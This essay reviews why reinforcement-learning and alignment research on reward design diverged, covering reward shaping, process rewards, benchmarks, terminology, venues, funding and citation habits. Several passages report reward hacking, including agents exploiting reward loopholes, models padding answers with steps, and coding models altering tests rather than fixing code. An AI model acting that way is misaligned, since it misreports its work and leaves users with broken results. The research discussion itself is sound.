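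The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy depends on how finished answers are scored. Suppose a learned model assigns 0.3 to the starting prompt, 0.9 to a persuasive wrong answer and 0.6 to a clumsy correct one, and the developer multiplies the shaping reward by 5. If correctness earns a further reward of 1, the wrong answer earns 5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 3 and the correct one earns 1 + 5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 2.5. Giving every finished answer the same potential prevents shaping from favoring the wrong answer.

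In *Rewarding Progress*, Amrith Setlur and colleagues (2024) reward each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance that a separate model will finish the solution correctly. Because adding a step to the text has only one possible result, this reward is potential-based whichever model finishes the solution. If the chances are exact, the condition on finished answers also holds, because each answer is either correct or incorrect. In practice, a trained network predicts the changes, and its errors may not cancel out over a whole answer. Setlur and colleagues report that RL with these rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than RL with a learned reward for the final answer alone.

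*Your Language Model Is Secretly a Q-Function*, a 2024 paper by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, cites the 1999 theorem and uses it to prove that DPO can represent any reward for individual tokens up to a shaping term, which does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The condition on finished answers holds in their setup. The route from RL into alignment work is fairly clear here, since Rafailov and two co-authors, Joey Hejna and Chelsea Finn, had earlier worked with Knox on a way of learning from preferences that uses the regret model.

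Other methods are closer to forecasting than to shaping. Pan, Liang and Lin describe PQM, which ranks steps by how promising they are, and TDRM, which revises each step's score using estimates for later steps. If training adds up these scores instead of rewarding the change between steps, an answer with ten steps that each score 0.8 earns 8, while an answer with five such steps earns 4. A model can then earn more reward by adding unnecessary steps. Marklund and colleagues analyzed this confusion of means and ends.

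### Objective mismatch

Nathan Lambert brought the idea of "objective mismatch" from model-based RL to RLHF. In model-based RL, an agent learns to predict what its actions will do and uses the predictions to plan. Lambert and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that training makes the predictions accurate on average, while the agent needs them to be accurate where its decisions depend on them. For instance, a model of a robot arm could have a low average error but be wrong about the last centimeter before a cup, so the arm would knock the cup over. They found that more accurate predictions did not reliably lead to better control, and proposed giving more weight in training to the data that mattered most for the task.

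In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Roberto Calandra, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, applied the idea to RLHF, where success at one stage of training does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a higher reward-model benchmark score does not reliably lead to better results after RLHF.

The diagnosis was easier to apply to RLHF than the remedy. In the control tasks, researchers could use the task reward to tell which prediction errors mattered. RLHF developers have no such measure, which is why they use a learned reward. Shang and colleagues weight a reward model's mistakes by the harm they do, which is similar in spirit to the 2020 proposal, but their method still needs a trusted reward to identify the mistakes.

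## Why the literatures separated: evidence about venues, funding and aims

RL and alignment researchers mostly asked different questions about rewards, and this explains more of the separation than their venues, funders or terminology do. RL researchers usually needed a fixed reward to compare learning algorithms, while alignment researchers asked whether the reward was the right one. Researchers' habit of citing recent work helps explain why they stopped citing early research on preferences, but this happened in both literatures. No study seems to have tested these explanations directly on the two literatures, and much of the evidence therefore comes from neighboring fields.

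### Five explanations and what they predict

Several of the explanations could be true at once, but they predict gaps in different places.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Different questions | Papers that ask the same question about rewards cite each other across the divide |
| Different vocabulary | Authors miss relevant work that uses other terms, even when they share its aims |
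| Different venues and funders | Authors who share a conference or a donor leave smaller gaps |
| Ordinary specialization | Gaps are just as large within RL, or between fields with no link to AI safety |
| Citing recent work | Authors omit old papers from their own field too, but not new papers from the other |

### Rewards that came with the benchmark

In their 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish algorithm design, which aims to build agents that get a high reward whatever the reward is, from reward design, which aims to write rewards that capture what the designer intends. An agent that exploits a loophole is a good sign for the algorithm but a failure of reward design. They blame such failures on the description of the task rather than the learning algorithm.

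Benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers compare algorithms, discouraged discussion of reward design. Suppose two teams train agents on the same boat-racing game, and the agents score 1,000 and 800 points. If both teams used the game's own score as the reward, the first algorithm did better at the task as set. If one team had changed the reward to favor finishing the race, the scores would no longer be comparable. A fair comparison therefore requires every team to keep the benchmark's reward. Researchers then have no reason to defend the reward or cite research on choosing one, and reviewers have no choice of reward to check. Whoever built the benchmark had already chosen the reward, and for Atari games that was a game company designing for human players.

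The habit seems to have persisted where no benchmark supplied the reward. In the audit of rewards for self-driving cars, nine of the ten papers studied closely left out part of the task's definition. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests that the researchers did not consider reward design a critical part of their work, though the slide labels this speculation. Lack of space could also explain some of the omissions. Eight of the ten papers used shaping rewards, but only two acknowledged it and only one mentioned that shaping can do harm.

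Applied RL researchers could have found advice on designing rewards without reading alignment research. Knox points out that two standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig's on AI and Sutton and Barto's on RL, give almost the same advice, which is to reward what one wants to achieve and not how one thinks the agent should behave. The gap between RL's own textbooks and its applied papers was therefore about as wide as any gap between RL and alignment. Ordinary specialization could explain this, but so could people looking up research on rewards only when they regard the reward as a problem.

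The six reference lists compared earlier suggest that papers treating reward design as a problem usually cite well-known work from both literatures, but *Concrete Problems* does not cite the shaping theorem, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* does not cite the work on optimal rewards. Not all RL researchers took rewards as given. Those who studied shaping thought hard about them, but mainly to make learning faster.

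Krakovna and colleagues also offer a reason the question became more pressing over time. A strong algorithm is more likely than a weak one to find the intricate solution that a slightly wrong reward allows. If a weak algorithm never finds it, the designer sees roughly the intended behavior. While agents could barely learn their tasks, working on algorithms was a sensible priority, and neglecting reward design did little harm.

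### Different words for the same methods

Language-model research contains a similar split that has little to do with AI safety. Evaluation metrics score generated text much as reward models do, but developers use the scores to report quality rather than to train models. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) took up to 300 papers per year from the research on each, for 2021 to 2025, and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words that indicate the field, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, and the share changed little over the five years. Gehrmann adds that the two fields use different terms for the same methods.

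Gehrmann classified almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers as internal to their field. But Gehrmann counted "reinforcement" and "policy" among the signs of reward-model research, so a citation of a classic RL paper would often have counted as internal.

The split did measurable harm. One benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the better of two translations. Its creators found that good performance on the easy cases did not carry over to the hard ones, and concluded that reward models needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but they did not test any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old metric that was tiny by current standards. On hard cases from English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, one of the two best language models on the test. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English (59% against 77%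 when the source was Chinese), so the older field's metric solved only part of the problem.

Researchers who study reward models and those who study metrics have similar aims and often work on the same products, yet they grew apart without a separate movement, forum or donor. Ordinary specialization can therefore produce a gap like the one between RL and alignment. We can't tell from this example how much of the gap is due to vocabulary, because the two fields also cite different venues. Reward-model papers cite mostly machine learning conferences, while papers on metrics cite a wider range.

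Differences in terminology made searching harder. Knox's lecture lists "fitness", "utility" and negative "cost" as other fields' names for what RL researchers call return. Knox looked for precise definitions of safety terms, found none, and wrote new ones. Knox defined "outer alignment", for example, as the condition that the problem given to an optimizer is aligned, whether or not its solution is. An RL researcher who searched for "reward design" would probably miss a discussion of outer alignment.

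In his lecture on the history of RLHF, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert traces the concept of cost to control theory, reward to psychology and RL, and preference to the study of human choice. RLHF developers treated the three as interchangeable, so they adopted RL's algorithms without the guarantees that come with a fixed, known reward. Lambert finds IRL "oddly absent" from RLHF practice, given how close the ideas are. A possible reason is that many IRL methods train a new policy each time they revise the reward, which would take a great deal of computation with a large language model. Differences in vocabulary are an unlikely reason, since alignment researchers knew IRL well.

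### Forums and conferences

Alignment researchers built their own publishing culture. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes an "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Citing the study, a later proposal for research standards, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes close-knit networks that share jargon, rely heavily on trust and reputation, and risk everyone coming to think alike.

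*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes the same habits, reporting that some researchers publish first, or mainly, on the forum LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, a writer must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave for avoiding machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. This evidence is anecdotal, and Transformer's main funder is also one of the largest donors to AI safety, although the article criticizes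 the community.

If separate venues were the main cause of the gap, it should shrink where both groups publish at the same conferences, as they increasingly do. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and 97% of them appeared at ordinary machine learning and language processing conferences, including ICML and AAAI, where RL researchers also publish.

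The count is a limited test because Silva and Oduro started from conference papers, so they could not show how much safety work never leaves the forums. Publishing at the same conference also doesn't guarantee much contact between researchers, since ICML alone accepted 3,330 papers in 2025. Much of the safety work was on other subjects. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 398 were on alignment training.

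Evidence from individual papers is more direct, and it does not favor the venue explanation. *Inverse Reward Design* was peer reviewed at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but it omitted the shaping theorem, as the preprint *Concrete Problems* had. Russell, who co-authored both *Inverse Reward Design* and the paper that proved the theorem, plainly knew of it.

Forum writers may also have known about RL research. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, an Alignment Forum post, implies that no such field exists. In the comments, its author says the field should include reward shaping and IRL, and so knew of these topics but did not regard them as one body of work. Counting citations between forum posts and RL papers, in both directions, would show whether this case is typical.

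Specialized conferences may deter readers from outside computer science more than they separate RL and alignment researchers, since both groups know those conferences. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that social scientists cited AI research less than its growth would suggest. They suggested that the field had become harder to follow because AI researchers preferred topic-specific conferences and a growing share of the work came from industry.

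### Who paid for the work

Philanthropy, an unusual source of research money, provided nearly all the alignment grants up to 2020 in the data behind *A genealogy of AI safety*. Large government grants followed from 2023. The biggest early donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. If separate funding had kept alignment and RL researchers apart, we would expect Open Philanthropy's grants to have gone to people with few ties to RL.

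Some of the main early grants paid for some of the strongest links between alignment research on rewards and RL. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million over two years to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and also supported the work on EPIC. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million for general support, the same year OpenAI and DeepMind published their method for learning from human preferences. Donors may well have also influenced which questions these researchers asked. The dataset, which one person compiled, lists no separate grants for reward modeling, so we cannot tell from it how much money went to the topic.

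Company funding seems to have had a small effect on what papers cite. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences up to 2022. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work about 2% more often than papers with other funding did, and the work they cited was more recent. The funding data come mainly from acknowledgments, where company staff may not thank their own employer, so the industry group could be missing papers from laboratories such as OpenAI.

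### The habit of citing recent work

*Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a paper from language processing, defines "citational amnesia" as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work that is more than a few years old. Nobody can measure this directly, because it takes an expert to judge which old papers are relevant, but the age of cited papers is easy to calculate.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, measured the age of the works cited in about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. The average age fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.2 years in natural language processing, but rose from 13.0 to 14.2 years in algorithms and data structures. Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to the speed of AI research, not to a bias against older papers.

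A simple model shows how growth alone could lower the average. Suppose the number of papers is multiplied by G each year, and authors pick their references at random from all earlier years. The average age of a reference is then

G / (G − 1)

If a literature grows 10% a year, G is 1.1 and the average age is 11 years. If it grows 40% a year, the average age is 3.5 years. Machine learning preprints in this dataset grew about twentyfold over the period, or roughly 40% a year, although some of that growth came from authors who had previously published elsewhere. On this model, machine learning researchers in 2022 cited older work than they would have if they had chosen papers at random.

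Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree that growth in the number of papers explains why fields cite less old work. They compared 20 fields and found that the share of references more than ten years old had fallen from its peak in many of them, by 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning. After adjusting for the number of papers, they still found a drop of 10.4% in language processing. However, they adjusted by dividing the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers. The adjusted figure falls when a field grows, even if its citation age stays the same, so the method cannot rule out growth as the cause.

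Whatever the reason, a paper from 2011 now competes with far more recent ones for a place in a reference list. This fits the absence of Akrour and colleagues' work from all six lists, including those of the RL papers. It also fits a case Gehrmann describes, in which OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cites none of the earlier research that used RL to train text generators, though much of it was only four to six years old.

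Recency does not explain the rest of the pattern. Alignment papers cite the 1999 shaping theorem, which is older than Akrour's work. The 2024 RL review by Ibrahim and colleagues also cites that theorem but omits alignment work from 2018 to 2022. Authors left out the less famous older papers and overlooked some newer ones from the other community.

### Multiple discovery and famous names

In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, because once enough groundwork exists, more than one person is likely to take the next step. On this view, duplication is weak evidence of how far apart two communities are. The closest cases in research on rewards support this. The two teams that proposed learning from preferences in 2011 both belonged to mainstream machine learning,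 as did the two that analyzed identifiability in 2021.

In a 1968 paper, Merton described the Matthew effect, named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. When a famous scientist and an obscure one do comparable work, the famous one tends to get more of the credit. Merton thought this unfair to individuals but sometimes useful for science, because readers notice a well-known name and the idea spreads faster.

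Later authors often cite only Christiano and colleagues for preference learning, which looks like an example of this effect, although they do so partly because the 2017 team succeeded on much harder tasks. The effect better describes citations between the two literatures, where authors cite the other side's most famous paper and rarely any others.

### Signs of merging by late 2026

RL researchers held the first conference devoted to their field in August 2024, in Amherst, Massachusetts. Sony AI's *Reinforcement Learning Conference 2024* describes a review process that prioritizes rigorous methods over perceived importance, and a journal for the accepted papers. The organizers included safety in the program, although a specialized venue could have deepened the separation between the two literatures. Hanna's call for workshop proposals, *RL Conference 2024* (2024), listed safety among the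 possible topics. Cameron Allen, Micah Carroll and Davis Foote of CHAI then helped organize a workshop on it, according to CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW) @ RLC 2024* (2024).

Another workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference shows that the two literatures can share language without sharing aims. The abstract of the *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards* calls it crucial to design a reward that aligns with human intent, wording that would also fit an alignment paper. One of the workshop's papers, *The Reward Problem*, urges researchers to stop writing reward functions by hand. Alignment researchers had often said the same because handwritten rewards can be dangerous, but *The Reward Problem* argues that human effort holds back progress in AI.

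Some researchers have also moved toward AI safety. Jacob Hilton studied RL at OpenAI until 2023, co-wrote the paper on over-optimizing reward models, and went on to run the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Adam Gleave, who led the work on EPIC, founded the safety organization FAR.AI. Knox, who began by training agents with live human feedback, now proposes an "AI safety agenda" for reward design. It aims to find where reward design can cause dangerous misalignment, fix the problem if possible, and otherwise identify where not to use reward design. A 2026 sociology paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" in which people with mixed credentials connect universities and companies.

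Commercial pressure may do more than any workshop to bring the two literatures together. A coding model that changes the tests instead of fixing the program earns its reward but leaves the customer with a broken program, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported faults of this kind. A company that sells such a model cannot treat its use of the loophole as a sign of a good algorithm. Its developers have to get both the algorithm and the reward right, which removes much of the reason for studying them separately.

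New gaps can also open between research communities. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. *Transformer* reports that researchers in language processing have complained that many newcomers to this field ignore mainstream conferences and end up reinventing existing methods.

### The case for some separation

Keeping algorithm design separate from reward design had benefits. Fixed rewards let researchers compare results, and researchers later used the resulting algorithms to train agents on learned rewards. Separate institutions also gave alignment researchers room to work on a subject that, according to Krueger, most academics dismissed until recently as "very fringe". Reviewers who shared that view might have rejected early papers on agents that exploit their rewards, or pushed researchers toward more conventional topics.

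Gehrmann calls for closer collaboration but gives a different argument for limits on merging. If every good metric became a reward, Goodhart's law implies that no reliable check on reward hacking would remain. This is a reason to keep some measures out of training, but it does not require the people who build them to ignore each other's papers.

Others would say that the separation was never very deep. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh propose treating AI safety as a branch of technological safety, which would make reward hacking one more engineering fault and alignment research an extension of existing practice. A comparison with the split between AI safety and AI ethics gives this view some support. Roytburg and Miller trace that split to two disputes, in which critics of safety research argue that it diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms, and critics of ethics research argue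 that its recommendations are too vague to build into a system. RL and alignment researchers have no comparable quarrel. Alignment researchers train their agents with RL algorithms, and RL researchers cite alignment papers to explain why rewards matter.

That makes the remaining gaps easier to close, but they can still lead to mistakes, such as Osei's overstated guarantee for shaping.
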